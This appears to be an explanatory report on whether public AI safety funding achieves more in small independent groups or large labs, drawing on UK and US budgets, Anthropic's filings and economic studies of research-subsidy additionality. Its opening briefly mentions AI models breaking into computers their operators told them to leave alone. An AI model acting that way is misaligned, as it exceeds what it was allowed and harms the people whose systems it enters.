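# How to divide public funding for AI safety research between small and large organisations

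## What choice does a public funder of AI safety research face?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to make that harm less likely. Some researchers test whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon, or whether it breaks into computers that its operators told it to leave alone. Others look for remedies. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended. Control researchers look for ways to use a system safely even if alignment fails, and interpretability researchers study the internal workings of models to learn how they reach their outputs. Britain and the United States each set up a government body for this kind of work in 2023. Any government that funds it has to decide whether additional money would achieve more in a small independent group or in a large, well-funded organisation.

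What counts as AI safety research depends partly on politics. The tasks of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) include evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and working on safeguards, alignment and control. It was called the AI *Safety* Institute until February 2025, and according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name accompanied a focus on serious risks with security implications. The American body has moved further away from safety. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the plans of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also "global adoption of American AI", which few safety researchers would consider part of their field. A workable test is whether the research aims to lower the risk from AI,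 or to produce knowledge that helps others lower it. A laboratory that uses AI to watch for new pathogens is a borderline case under that test.

The best-known organisations doing AI safety research are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. University groups do much of the rest. Other research comes from non-profits such as METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can finish unaided; start-ups such as Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools; government institutes; and individuals who rely on successive grants. Most of the non-profits and start-ups have between a handful and a few dozen staff. "Small independent group" means a non-profit, start-up or research team of fewer than about 50 people that neither belongs to a frontier lab nor trains frontier models. A "large organisation" has hundreds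 of staff or more, and may be a frontier lab, another company, a university or a government institute. AISI, which reports over 100 technical staff and is part of a government department, is harder to classify.

AI labs pay for their own safety teams out of revenue and investors' money. Philanthropists support many of the non-profits, and governments pay for their own institutes and for grants to outsiders. The AI Security Institute does research in-house and also reports more than £15m in grant funding. One of its programmes, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to work on alignment.

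### The sums involved

In October 2025, AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a research budget that planned £66m for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and then £60m a year until 2029/30, or £240m over those four years (DSIT, 2025). The department described this as enough to maintain current operations. An opinion piece in Mint in September 2026 repeated the figure of "about £66 million" a year, which is right only for 2025/26.

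HM Treasury announced an additional £120m for AISI on 24 October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), to pay for testing, research and technical standards. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the pledge followed a series of security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If AISI spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise from £60m to £100m a year; over a longer period the rise would be smaller.

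The £120m was part of a package of more than £700m, at least £415m of it for "AI security", according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. Most of the £415m is not for safety research in the sense above. It includes £165m for biosecurity, £70m for a centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems and £60m for a cyber-defence scheme. For comparison, UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, has committed £1.6bn to AI in general over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

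The American counterpart is far smaller, and sources disagree about its budget. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress allowed it "up to" $10m for fiscal 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST, put the figure at $11.0m. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of $15m and thinks the centre needs at least $84m a year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, uses the $10m figure and calls it about an eighth of the British budget, which fits AISI's £60m without the October money. The administration has requested $28.0m for fiscal 2027, but this is still only a request. Congress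 had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* notes.

The labs' money is on a far larger scale. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had to disclose its finances. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reached the US securities regulator on 17 November. Citing the original filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenues of $41m in 2023, $386m in 2024, $4.59bn in 2025 and $16.29bn in the first half of 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17bn for that quarter alone, along with slower growth and a return to an operating loss. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the interim ones, so the 2026 figures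 should be read as unaudited.

At $17bn a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $185m a day. AISI's planned yearly budget of £60m is about $80m, or less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue, at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120m to $161m). Revenue is not profit or a safety budget, and the company had an operating loss of $8.06bn in 2025 and of $693m in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for that half-year was much larger, at $80.7bn, but this is mostly an accounting effect, which the wire report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* traces to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into shares. The company is not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts its funds on hand at $131bn and says it has spent little of what it raised. A grant of a few million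 pounds could therefore change what the company chooses to do, but not what it can afford.

### Why governments pay for research at all

When a company pays for a discovery, part of the benefit goes to rivals, customers and strangers, because knowledge is hard to keep private. Economists call that part a spillover. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow concluded around 1960 that companies left to themselves therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society, which is now the standard view.

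A company will decline a project that costs £1m and would bring society £3m if the company could capture only £0.8m of that benefit. If public money covers a quarter of the cost (a subsidy rate of 25 per cent), the company pays £0.75m and goes ahead. But if the company could have captured £1.2m, it would have gone ahead without the subsidy, so the public money buys no additional research. This is crowding out, where public money replaces money that the recipient, or another funder, would have spent on the same research.

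Safety research fits the argument well in some respects. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everybody, but a lab whose model caused one could lose at most what the lab is worth. Rivals can also easily copy a good test for dangerous behaviour once somebody has published it. And a cautious lab falls behind if the others carry on. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will voluntarily let in outside evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Companies behave this way when restraint would put them at a disadvantage and others would share the benefit.

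The case for public funding is weaker where labs gain from making their products safe. A lab can lose a client if its model leaks the client's data or deletes its files, so it has a strong reason to pay for research that prevents such failures. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Financial Express. The case is stronger for work that no customer will pay for, such as comparing several labs' models without a stake in the result, or studying failures that may appear only in later and more capable systems. However, the two kinds of work often use the same technique, which makes it hard for a funder to tell them apart. A method that makes a model follow instructions more closely helps to sell the model and may also make it safer, and labs have no reason to record spending on the two purposes separately.

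Anthropic warns in the filing that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and apply matching safety measures. This is only weak evidence that private money will not pay for enough safety, since a prospectus lists nearly every risk over which a shareholder might later sue.

### A formula for the value of a public pound

Two things have to go right for a grant to be worth its cost. The money has to cause research that would not otherwise have happened, and that research has to be of some use. The two multiply:

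value per public pound = additionality × usefulness

Additionality is the amount of extra research a grant causes per pound of public money. It is zero when public money completely crowds out other funding, one when each public pound adds a pound of research, and more than one when a grant attracts other funding. DSIT estimates that a pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research spending on average; if the public pound caused all of that spending, additionality would be three. Usefulness, which nobody can observe directly, is the reduction in AI risk, or the knowledge that helps reduce it, per unit of extra research.

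Because the factors multiply, a grant achieves nothing if either is zero. This happens when a lab would have paid for the project anyway, however good the project is, and when a project exists only because of the grant but teaches nobody anything. Otherwise, greater usefulness can make up for lower additionality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that additionality is 0.3 at a frontier lab and 0.9 at a small independent group. The lab's extra research then has to be three times as useful as the group's to justify the same grant. That is easy to believe for an experiment that only the lab can run, but not for a survey of published work.

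Public funders already reason in roughly this way. When AISI opened a grant fund to researchers and non-profits worldwide in March 2025, DSIT said it would judge proposals on their potential impact and give priority to "innovations that would not be realised without this support". That second criterion is hard to judge, because every applicant can claim to meet it and the funder rarely sees what an applicant does after a refusal.

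The formula also leaves out what a recipient does with the money a grant frees up. A small safety non-profit will mostly spend it on its next safety project, but a frontier lab may spend it on building more capable models. Mowshowitz takes the core of Anthropic's business plan to be recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Crowding out at a lab could then do net harm, which the formula would count as zero. The effect is probably too small to matter for grants of a few million pounds to a company of Anthropic's size, but it would grow with the grant.

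### The next pound and the average pound

A funder with a new budget decides where the next pound goes. The marginal return is what that pound achieves, and it can differ greatly from the average return on all the money spent so far.

Suppose that a large lab's safety team has spent £100m and produced 200 useful results, while a small group has spent £2m and produced three. With another £1m, the lab would produce half a result on expectation, because it funded its best ideas long ago. The group would produce one, because it has a good project planned that it cannot afford. The next £1m should therefore go to the group, even though the lab has averaged two results per million pounds and the group one and a half.

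The opposite could just as easily be true. A group of five may have nobody to manage the people another £1m would hire, while a university institute with its computers already running may need only one more researcher to use them. The choice depends on how fast returns fall as funding increases, and a past average gives little information about that. DSIT's estimate that each pound spent on public research yields £8 of net benefits in the long run is also an average, taken over research of every kind, so a minister cannot use it to work out what the next £1m for AI safety would achieve, let alone where to put it.

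### Five meanings of "small"

People who argue for funding small groups tend to have several properties in mind at once.

The simplest measure of an organisation's size is its number of staff. A large employer is more likely to have its own money for a project, so headcount mainly affects additionality, meaning whether the grant funds work that would not otherwise happen. The size of the grant is a separate matter, since a university with thousands of staff can receive £50,000 and a team of ten can receive £50m. Grant size affects how far down its list of ideas the recipient goes. The organisation's age also matters. A new group has no record for a funder to judge and often no other funder, so a grant to it is riskier but also more likely to determine whether the group exists.

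Access to frontier models determines which experiments are possible. Staff at a lab can inspect a model's internals and training data, while most outsiders get only the access that any customer gets. But an organisation can have good access without being a lab. AISI reports priority access to top models, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200m in prepaid credits for using their models. Such credits are relevant to the last property, independence from the labs, which is whether a group can publish bad news about a company without losing money, jobs or access. A government institute has an advantage here, though it may answer to somebody else. Two former officials told AP anonymously that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research,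 so its new findings do little to help safety work outside government.

Two cases show how far the five can come apart.

| | Three-person team in a large university | New non-profit with a nine-figure grant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the organisation | Thousands | Few, at least at first |
| Size of the grant | Usually small | Very large |
| Age | Old university, perhaps a new team | New |
| Access to frontier models | Usually what any customer can buy | Whatever it can negotiate |
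| Independence from labs | High, unless a lab pays for the team | Depends on who gave the grant and where the staff came from |

The university has a large budget, but the team may not be able to draw on it. If the university already pays the professor's salary, a grant towards that salary adds little research, while a grant for a doctoral student whom nobody else would fund adds a great deal. The team is small in terms of who does the work, but whether it counts as small or large in terms of who else might pay depends on what the grant buys.

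The non-profit is in the opposite position. A group like Resolution is new, so it would count as small by any test based on age. But with a grant of this size, it already has more money than it can quickly spend, so the marginal return on extra public funding may be low until it has hired people and used what it has. A funder who sorted applicants by headcount would class this group as needy and the university team as rich. Most economic studies of research subsidies have to sort recipients in a similar way, by staff numbers, age or size of grant, because that is what official records contain.

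## Do subsidies cause more extra research in small firms than in large ones?

Research subsidies to companies usually seem to cause more extra research in small firms than in large ones. Economists have studied these subsidies for decades, and most of those who compared firms by size found this pattern, though a few found the reverse. The estimates are less precise than they look, and a "small" firm can have four employees in one study and 249 in another.

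Most of these economists ask what a grant does to the recipient's *own* research spending. Additionality counts all the extra research per public pound, so the two measures differ by one:

additionality = 1 + (change in the firm's own research spending ÷ subsidy)

Additionality is therefore one if the firm keeps spending as much of its own money as before. Many economists, however, use the word only when the firm's own spending rises, so by "no additionality" they may mean a value of one on this scale rather than zero.

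### What the firm would have done anyway

Measuring the effect of a grant requires knowing what the firm would have spent without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing firms that got grants with firms that didn't can be badly misleading. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2000) shows this using surveys of between 163 and 196 Israeli manufacturing firms a year from 1990 to 1995. In 1995 the subsidised firms spent an average of 8.7m shekels of their own money on research, and the others spent 1.3m. But the subsidised firms also had twice as many employees (442 against 221), and big firms do more research with or without a grant.

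Lach then took only firms that had received no subsidy the year before, and compared those that now got one with those that still did not. The large gap disappeared. The estimated effect was negative in some years and positive in others, and was not statistically significant in any year, so chance could easily account for it.

Comparing firms that received grants with firms that did not can overstate or understate the effect of a grant. If officials pick the firms with the best projects, those firms would have spent more on research anyway, and the comparison overstates the effect. If firms apply because they have run out of money, they would have cut their research without the grant, and the comparison understates it. Using rejected applicants as the comparison group does not remove this bias, because panels reject applicants for reasons that can also affect how much they spend on research.

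Economists have two main ways around the problem. One is to give more weight to the unsubsidised firms that most resemble the subsidised ones in age, sales, industry and so on. This corrects only for differences recorded in the data, and company registers don't record, for example, that a firm applied because its scientists had just had a good idea.

The other is a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants that scored just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the grant. The result holds only for applicants near the cut-off. For a funder with a new budget, this is closer to a strength because extra money would reach those applicants, though critics often count it as a weakness.

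### How a grant changes a firm's plans

The main argument that size matters is about cash. A grant can revive a project that a firm dropped because it could not afford it. A rich firm can apply for a grant for a project it had already planned, and take the money without doing any extra research.

Lach explains this with an accounting exercise in which a firm has several possible projects and applies for a subsidy for one. The table below follows his reasoning with invented sums, for a project that costs £100,000 and a grant that pays half.

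| Without the grant | With the grant | Extra research | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm drops the project | It runs the project | £100,000 | 2 |
| The firm drops the project | It runs the project, but stops another worth £80,000 because it has too few engineers | £20,000 | 0.4 |
| The firm runs the project | It spends the £50,000 it saves on research it could not afford before | £50,000 | 1 |
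| The firm runs the project | It spends the £50,000 it saves on marketing | Nothing | 0 |

The value in the top row is two only because the firm has to match the grant. If the grant covered the whole cost of a project that would otherwise not have gone ahead, the value would be one. In the third row, the firm would have done the project named on the application anyway, but the grant still pays for extra research because the firm was short of cash for other research.

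Large firms have more opportunities to get subsidies for research they would have done anyway. *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (2023), a Czech study published by the research centre IDEA, points out that they run many projects at once, so they can apply with one that is likely to win and that they would carry out in any case. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo (2025), in *When More Is Not Better*, add that very large firms tend to fix their research budgets years ahead and have well-informed staff who prepare applications. Officials may not screen these projects out. Lach notes that they are under pressure to avoid the appearance of waste, so they favour projects with a high chance of success, which a firm or its bank would have paid for anyway.

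A small firm often has nothing that a bank will accept as security, since its main assets are ideas and skilled people. A grant may therefore pay for research it could not otherwise fund. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Finland, where Hyytinen and Toivanen found that government funding raised research spending and sales growth among the small and medium-sized firms that had the most trouble raising money. Winning a competitive grant may also reassure private investors who cannot judge the research themselves.

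Still, headcount is only a stand-in for cash, since a small start-up may have just raised a large investment round. A firm may also be short of money because investors judged its plans poor. Fornaro reports two Finnish studies, one of which he co-wrote, in which subsidies were associated with the survival of less efficient firms. A grant to such a firm could lead to a lot of extra research that is of little use.

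### Israel, Britain and the Czech Republic

In the published version of the Israeli study (Lach 2002), each shekel of subsidy to small firms led them to spend 11 more shekels of their own on research, which makes additionality 12. In large firms, the effect on own spending was negative but not statistically significant. Averaged over all the subsidy money, a shekel brought in 0.23 shekels of extra private spending, also not statistically significant. The average is so low because most of the money went to large firms. In Lach's working paper, firms with more than 300 employees made up 23 per cent of the sample but received between 66 and 82 per cent of the subsidies, depending on the year.

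The Israeli result is more credible as evidence that subsidies raised small firms' own research spending than as evidence that they raised it by 11 shekels per shekel of subsidy. The scheme usually paid half of a project's cost, so a wholly new project would raise the firm's own spending by one shekel per shekel of subsidy. To reach 11, firms must also have spent ten shekels of their own on other research. Lach suggests that a grant might lead to such spending because a laboratory built for the subsidised project makes later projects cheaper, and staff can use what they learned on them. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the estimate. The working paper's year-by-year comparison also contains only 43 cases in which a firm went from no subsidy to a subsidy, and few of those firms can have been small.

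The average is not very stable either. Two years earlier, Lach had estimated it at 0.41 rather than 0.23, and thought that was large enough to justify the programme.

According to the working paper, firms with up to 100 employees received between 6 and 12 per cent of the subsidies. If those are the small firms, and each shekel they received brought in 11 more, then a rough calculation from the overall average of 0.23 implies that each shekel given to larger firms displaced, on average, between about half a shekel and slightly more than one. The larger firms' additionality would then be between about 0.5 and slightly below zero. If 11 is an overestimate, this calculation also overstates the displacement.

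Another Israeli study, *The economic impact of subsidized industrial R&D in Israel* (2002), found that small firms received a sixth of the subsidies and contributed over a quarter of the gains. That is at least 1.7 times as much per shekel as the other firms contributed. But this comparison measures output, so it doesn't show how much of the research would have happened without the subsidies.

Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, used far more data, covering 43,650 British firms between 1998 and 2012. They reweighted the unsubsidised firms to resemble the subsidised ones and estimated how a subsidy changed the growth of a firm's own research spending relative to its turnover. A subsidy added 4.6 percentage points over the whole sample. The effect by firm size was as follows:

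| Firms by number of employees | Effect on growth of own research spending | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter (up to about 4) | +8.5 points | Yes |
| Second quarter (up to about 15) | +2.8 points | Yes |
| Third quarter (up to somewhere between 43 and 83) | +0.04 points | No |
| Largest quarter | +0.6 points | No |

The staff numbers are approximate, because Ugur and Trushin give the size distribution in tenths and the effects in quarters. They conclude that subsidies work in small firms and not in large ones, but half of the firms in their sample had no more than about 15 employees. A group of 30 people, which almost anyone would call small, falls in the third quarter, where the effect is almost zero. The result is clear only for the smallest quarter, which consists of firms of four people or fewer. The gap in effect between that quarter and the largest is more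 than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between the second quarter and the largest is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

Firms with more than 205 employees received about 93 per cent of the subsidy money, going by the amounts that Ugur and Trushin report.

The subsidies to larger firms may still have increased total research. If a firm's own spending does not change, each pound of subsidy adds a pound of research, which is an additionality of one. Ugur and Trushin also looked at research staff as a share of all employees, which should rise if the public money pays for extra people. They found no significant rise in the larger half of firms and take this as a sign of crowding out. However, their estimates of the effects are based on whether a firm had a subsidy, not how big it was, so the results can't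 be converted into pounds of research per pound of grant.

The comparison group is also small, with 10,282 yearly observations of unsubsidised firms against 133,563 of subsidised ones. In the smallest quarter of firms, unsubsidised firms make up about 3 per cent of the observations, and the authors had to reweight these few to match the subsidised ones. They acknowledge that the small comparison group is a weakness. Other methods, including one that compares changes over time within firms, gave largely the same pattern by size.

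The British results also raise a difficulty for the argument that subsidies work by relieving a shortage of cash, since they should then work best when credit is scarce. During the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010, the effect on firms' own research spending was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 over the whole period. The effect on basic research, for which firms have the most trouble finding investors, was also small, at 0.6 points. Ugur and Trushin think that firms become more cautious when returns are uncertain, and that this cancels much of the benefit of the grant. A shortage of cash may therefore be necessary for a large effect but not sufficient.

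The paper's explanation of why size matters relies less on cash. It argues that firms grow large because their research succeeds, and that such firms already do nearly as much research as is worthwhile for them. The funder cannot see this, so a successful firm can present itself as one that needs help. Consistent with this, the firms that already spent the most on research relative to turnover for their industry hardly responded to subsidies, while those that spent the least responded strongly. The paper reports the results by size and by research intensity separately, so it doesn't show how a tiny firm that does almost nothing but research would respond.

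The Czech study has the cleanest design, a regression discontinuity on a grant programme called ALFA. It analysed firms with fewer than 250 employees separately from larger ones. In the smaller firms, research spending from both public and private sources rose during the project and stayed higher afterwards, so additionality was above one. In the large firms, public money replaced private money during the project. These firms also shifted spending from running costs to equipment, but their total research effort did not increase significantly, which puts additionality near zero. After the project ended, the effects on them were mostly insignificant.

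The study found no positive effect of the extra research on patents, employment, sales or productivity, in small or large firms and at any subsidy size. Patents and sales are poor measures of what a firm has learned, and some benefits may take longer to appear. Even so, the smaller firms spent more on research for years without any visible result, which is a reminder that additionality is only one of the two factors in a grant's value.

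Sancho-Bosch and Huergo list three other studies that found larger effects in small and medium-sized firms: González and Pazó (2008), Huergo and Moreno (2017), and Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen (2019). The last measures the effect of British regional aid on jobs and investment, so it shows how firms respond to public money in general but gives little evidence about research. The Czech study cites Bronzini and Iachini's 2014 work on Italy as further support for a difference by size.

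### Does the amount matter? The Spanish study

These other studies all compare firms that had a grant with firms that did not. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo instead ask how a firm's own research spending changes with the size of its grant. They use 1,996 yearly observations of 738 Spanish manufacturing firms between 2008 and 2018, including only years in which a firm had a subsidy. The grants range from €2,200 to €31m.

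Firms that get large grants differ from firms that get small ones, so the authors first reweighted the sample until the size of the grant no longer went together with a firm's age, sales, productivity, patents or other recorded traits. They then fitted a curve for each of four size classes:

log of own research spending = a + b × (log of subsidy) + c × (log of subsidy)²

If b is positive and c is negative, the curve is an inverted U that peaks where the log of the subsidy equals −b ÷ 2c. For small firms, b is 10.37 and c is −0.584, so the peak is at a log of about 8.9, or a subsidy of slightly more than €7,000.

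| | Up to 49 staff | 50 to 249 | 250 to 499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 285 | 882 | 368 | 461 |
| Average subsidy | €59,000 | €125,000 | €250,000 | €473,000 |
| Subsidy at which own spending peaks | €7,100 | €8,100 | €28,000 | No peak |
| Subsidy's share of research spending, on average | 64% | 54% | 44% | 35% |
| The same share at the peak | 36–41% | 31–32% | 17–25% | No peak |

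In the three smaller classes, firms' own spending rises with the subsidy up to a point and then falls. The subsidy share at which it starts to fall drops from roughly two fifths of research costs in small firms to about a fifth in large ones. In firms with 500 or more employees, own spending falls as the subsidy rises, whatever the subsidy level. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo conclude that funders should lower the maximum subsidy rate in several steps as firms get bigger. According to Ugur and Trushin, Britain's innovation agency, which followed European rules, already lowered its caps in two steps for most kinds of project, first for medium-sized firms and again for firms with 250 or more employees.

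To the left of the peak, an extra euro of subsidy brings in private money, so marginal additionality is above one. At the peak it is exactly one. To the right it is below one, but extra subsidy still adds research as long as the firm cuts its own spending by less than a euro for each extra euro it receives.

Almost all the grants lie beyond the peak. Only 8.5 per cent of observations fall below it for small firms, 2.2 per cent for medium-sized firms and 8.5 per cent for large ones. The authors suggest that many firms would have spent more of their own money if they had received smaller grants. They warn that the peaks are probably lower bounds, because the data contain few very small grants from which to estimate the rising part of the curve.

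A bookkeeping problem also makes the falling part of the curve doubtful. "Own spending" in this study is total research spending minus the subsidy. If a firm receives €60,000 for a three-year project, records all of it in the first year and spends €30,000 that year, its own spending is minus €30,000. A negative number has no logarithm, so the authors set such cases to one euro. Their tables show 429 of these cases, more than a fifth of all observations and 27 per cent of those for small firms, though they call them a small portion of the sample. Larger grants make such cases more likely, so the curve would bend downwards even if no firm had changed its behaviour.

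The slope suggests that something like this is happening. At the average grant for a small firm, the fitted curve implies that a 1 per cent larger subsidy goes with about 2.5 per cent less spending by the firm itself. It is hard to see why a firm would react so strongly. The authors tested for the timing problem by averaging grants and spending over consecutive years with a subsidy, and the curves kept their shape. But 305 of the 738 firms reported a subsidy in only one year, so their figures could not be averaged this way.

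The result for the largest firms is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Neither of the two coefficients that determine the line's shape is statistically significant on its own. Every firm in the sample had a subsidy, so the study cannot show whether a first grant causes any research. It loosely supports the claim that public money displaces more private money when it covers a large part of the research costs, and that this happens sooner in bigger firms. The euro amounts are not reliable enough to use in setting budgets.

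### Results that point the other way

Sancho-Bosch and Huergo also cite a 2016 study by Afcha and García-Quevedo, which found that subsidies had stronger effects on research inputs in larger firms. According to Lach, an older study by Wallsten found that a group of young, technology-intensive American companies cut their own research spending in the years after they won grants from the Small Business Innovation Research programme. These companies had already sold shares to the public, so they may not have been short of cash. If so, the result is consistent with the argument that subsidies cause more extra research in firms that are short of cash, and is evidence only against using a firm's size to judge whether it is short of cash.

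The largest pooled analysis is less encouraging about small firms than the single studies are. In 2016, Dimos and Pugh combined 660 estimates from 52 studies, and according to Ugur and Trushin's summary, studies that used data on small firms tended to report smaller effects. This is a serious objection, but the comparison mixes countries, decades and programmes. A study of small firms in one country may report a smaller effect than a study of all firms in another because the grants differed. Comparing small and large firms within one programme avoids this problem, and in those comparisons subsidies usually cause more extra research in the small firms.

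The effects of subsidies look modest when results are pooled. Fornaro reports that Dimos and Pugh corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones. They could then reject the idea that subsidies reduce private research, but found that subsidies raise it only weakly. This puts average additionality slightly above one, whereas DSIT's estimate would imply up to three. Ugur and Trushin report that 40 to 45 per cent of estimates in earlier reviews showed no increase in firms' own spending, or a fall.

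Fornaro's own review, from August 2026, is more favourable. He covers about twenty years of research on grants and tax credits and concludes that both raise private research spending, with less certain effects on innovation and productivity. Business Finland, an agency that gives such grants, funded the project, though Fornaro reports unfavourable studies too. He does not compare small and large firms systematically, but the studies he covers that do compare them tend to find larger effects in small firms. Grants in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna raised patenting more in smaller companies, and tax credits in American states raised patenting in small firms but not in large ones. Tax credits go to every firm that qualifies, so the American result is not evidence of how well officials choose which firms to fund.

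Publication bias could also distort the comparison by size. Studies of small firms often have small samples, and these firms' research spending varies a lot from year to year, so the estimates vary widely by chance. If high estimates get published more often than low ones, small firms will look more responsive to subsidies than they are. Lach's estimate of 11 shekels could be an example.

A deeper problem is that nearly all of this evidence measures spending, which can rise because a firm does more research or because it pays the same people more. One study that Fornaro cites, by Wolff and Reinthaler, found that subsidies in rich countries raised research spending more than the number of research staff, so part of the money may have gone to higher wages. Another found that Chinese firms responded to a tax incentive partly by relabelling other costs as research. Where skilled people are scarce,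 a grant may also just let one firm hire them from another. A study that follows only the recipient will count the hire as extra research and miss the loss at the other firm.

### What the difference means for a funder

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that additionality is 0.8 in a small group and 0.2 in a large lab. The lab's extra research then has to be four times as useful to justify the same grant:

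0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

The result depends heavily on the lab's additionality. If it is 0.4, the lab's research has to be only twice as useful as the group's, but if it is 0.1, the factor is eight. With the lab's additionality at 0.2, changing the group's from 0.8 to 0.6 only lowers the factor from four to three. The lab's additionality is also the more uncertain of the two. Large firms' additionality is near zero during the project in the Czech study, but could be near one in the British study if the firms' own spending stayed the same.

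Misreading economists' terminology here would seriously distort a funder's decision. Suppose a matched grant leads a small firm to start a project it would have dropped, giving an additionality of two, while a grant to a large firm leaves that firm's own spending unchanged. An economist may report the second grant as having "no additionality", and a funder who enters this as zero will rule out large recipients altogether. The correct value is one, because the grant itself still adds to research. The large firm's research therefore needs to be only twice as useful as the small firm's for the two grants to be equally worthwhile.

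A funder who is unsure of the lab's additionality should average the possible values before calculating the break-even factor. If additionality is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its expected value is 0.2 and the factor is still four, provided that the research would be equally useful in both cases. Using only the lower value would make the factor infinite and exclude the lab, despite an even chance that its additionality is 0.4.

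## Are many small grants better than a few large ones?

A funder with £10m could give a hundred grants of £100,000 or five of £2m, whatever the size of the organisations that receive them. The evidence mostly favours spreading the money up to a point, because results usually grow more slowly than the size of the grant, but some very small grants seem to have achieved nothing. Few studies test the choice directly. Most compare firms that got a grant with firms that didn't, which shows whether the grant worked but not whether two grants of half the size would have worked better.

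### The first award and the second

The US Department of Energy gives grants to small firms in two steps, under the same Small Business Innovation Research programme that Wallsten studied. In 2013, a firm could first apply for up to $150,000 to spend about nine months showing that its idea could work. Winners could then apply for up to $1m over two years to develop the idea. Firms do not have to add their own money.

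*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) uses a regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of these awards. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, so they cannot easily steer a favourite over the cut-off. The first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in young companies. In Howell's earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), that chance rose from 10 to 19 per cent. At that rate, about 11 grants, costing $1.7m in total, led to one more firm raising venture capital.

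The second award was nearly seven times as large and did much less. Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), gives these estimates:

| Effect on | First award (up to $150,000) | Second award (up to $1m) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | +250%, against an average of 12 | +100%, against an average of 20 |
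| Number of employees | +19% | Not significant |
| Total pay | +29% | Not significant |
| Revenue | +15% | Not significant |
| Average wage | +11% | Not significant |

Applying the percentages to the averages gives about 30 citation-weighted patents from the first award of $150,000 and about 20 from the second award of $1m, so the first produced about ten times as many per dollar. This calculation is crude because it applies one percentage to very different firms. The second award's effect on patents is also smaller and no longer statistically significant when the sample includes firms that had won before.

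The estimates for the second award are also less reliable. Each competition had too few applicants for a regression discontinuity, so Howell compared winners with losers. If officials picked the better firms, this comparison overstates the award's effect, so the bias cannot explain the weak result. But the estimates are imprecise, and Howell could have missed a moderate effect on jobs or revenue.

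A more serious difficulty for choosing a grant size is that every firm with the second award had already received the first. The comparison is therefore between a firm's first $150,000 and its next $1m. It does not show what would happen if the department gave $1m at once to a firm with no previous grant.

### Why the second award did so little

Howell thinks the first award works because it pays for a test. A young energy company may have a good technology but no way to prove it to investors. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a first award in May 2011 to build and test prototypes, and raised $1.6m from investors that November. Its chief executive said the results of this work had helped.

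The award seems to have helped firms by paying for a test of their technology. Once a firm has shown that its technology works, or that it doesn't, there is less to learn from another grant. The award is unlikely to have helped by signalling quality to investors, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would later succeed, so winning carried little information about quality. And if firms had benefited simply from having more money, the larger award should have done at least as well per dollar as the smaller one, which it did not.

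The second part of her explanation is that almost 40 per cent of the first-award winners never applied for the second award, according to her summary of her research in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Firms that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply, and in the 2014 draft just over half of them did not. They were deterred by rules that a firm could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. The department was therefore choosing among the remaining firms, many of which investors had presumably already turned down.

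Howell treats this as a flaw in the programme, but looser rules might not have helped much. If the firms with new venture capital had applied, the winners would have looked more successful, but many of those firms could have paid for the next project themselves.

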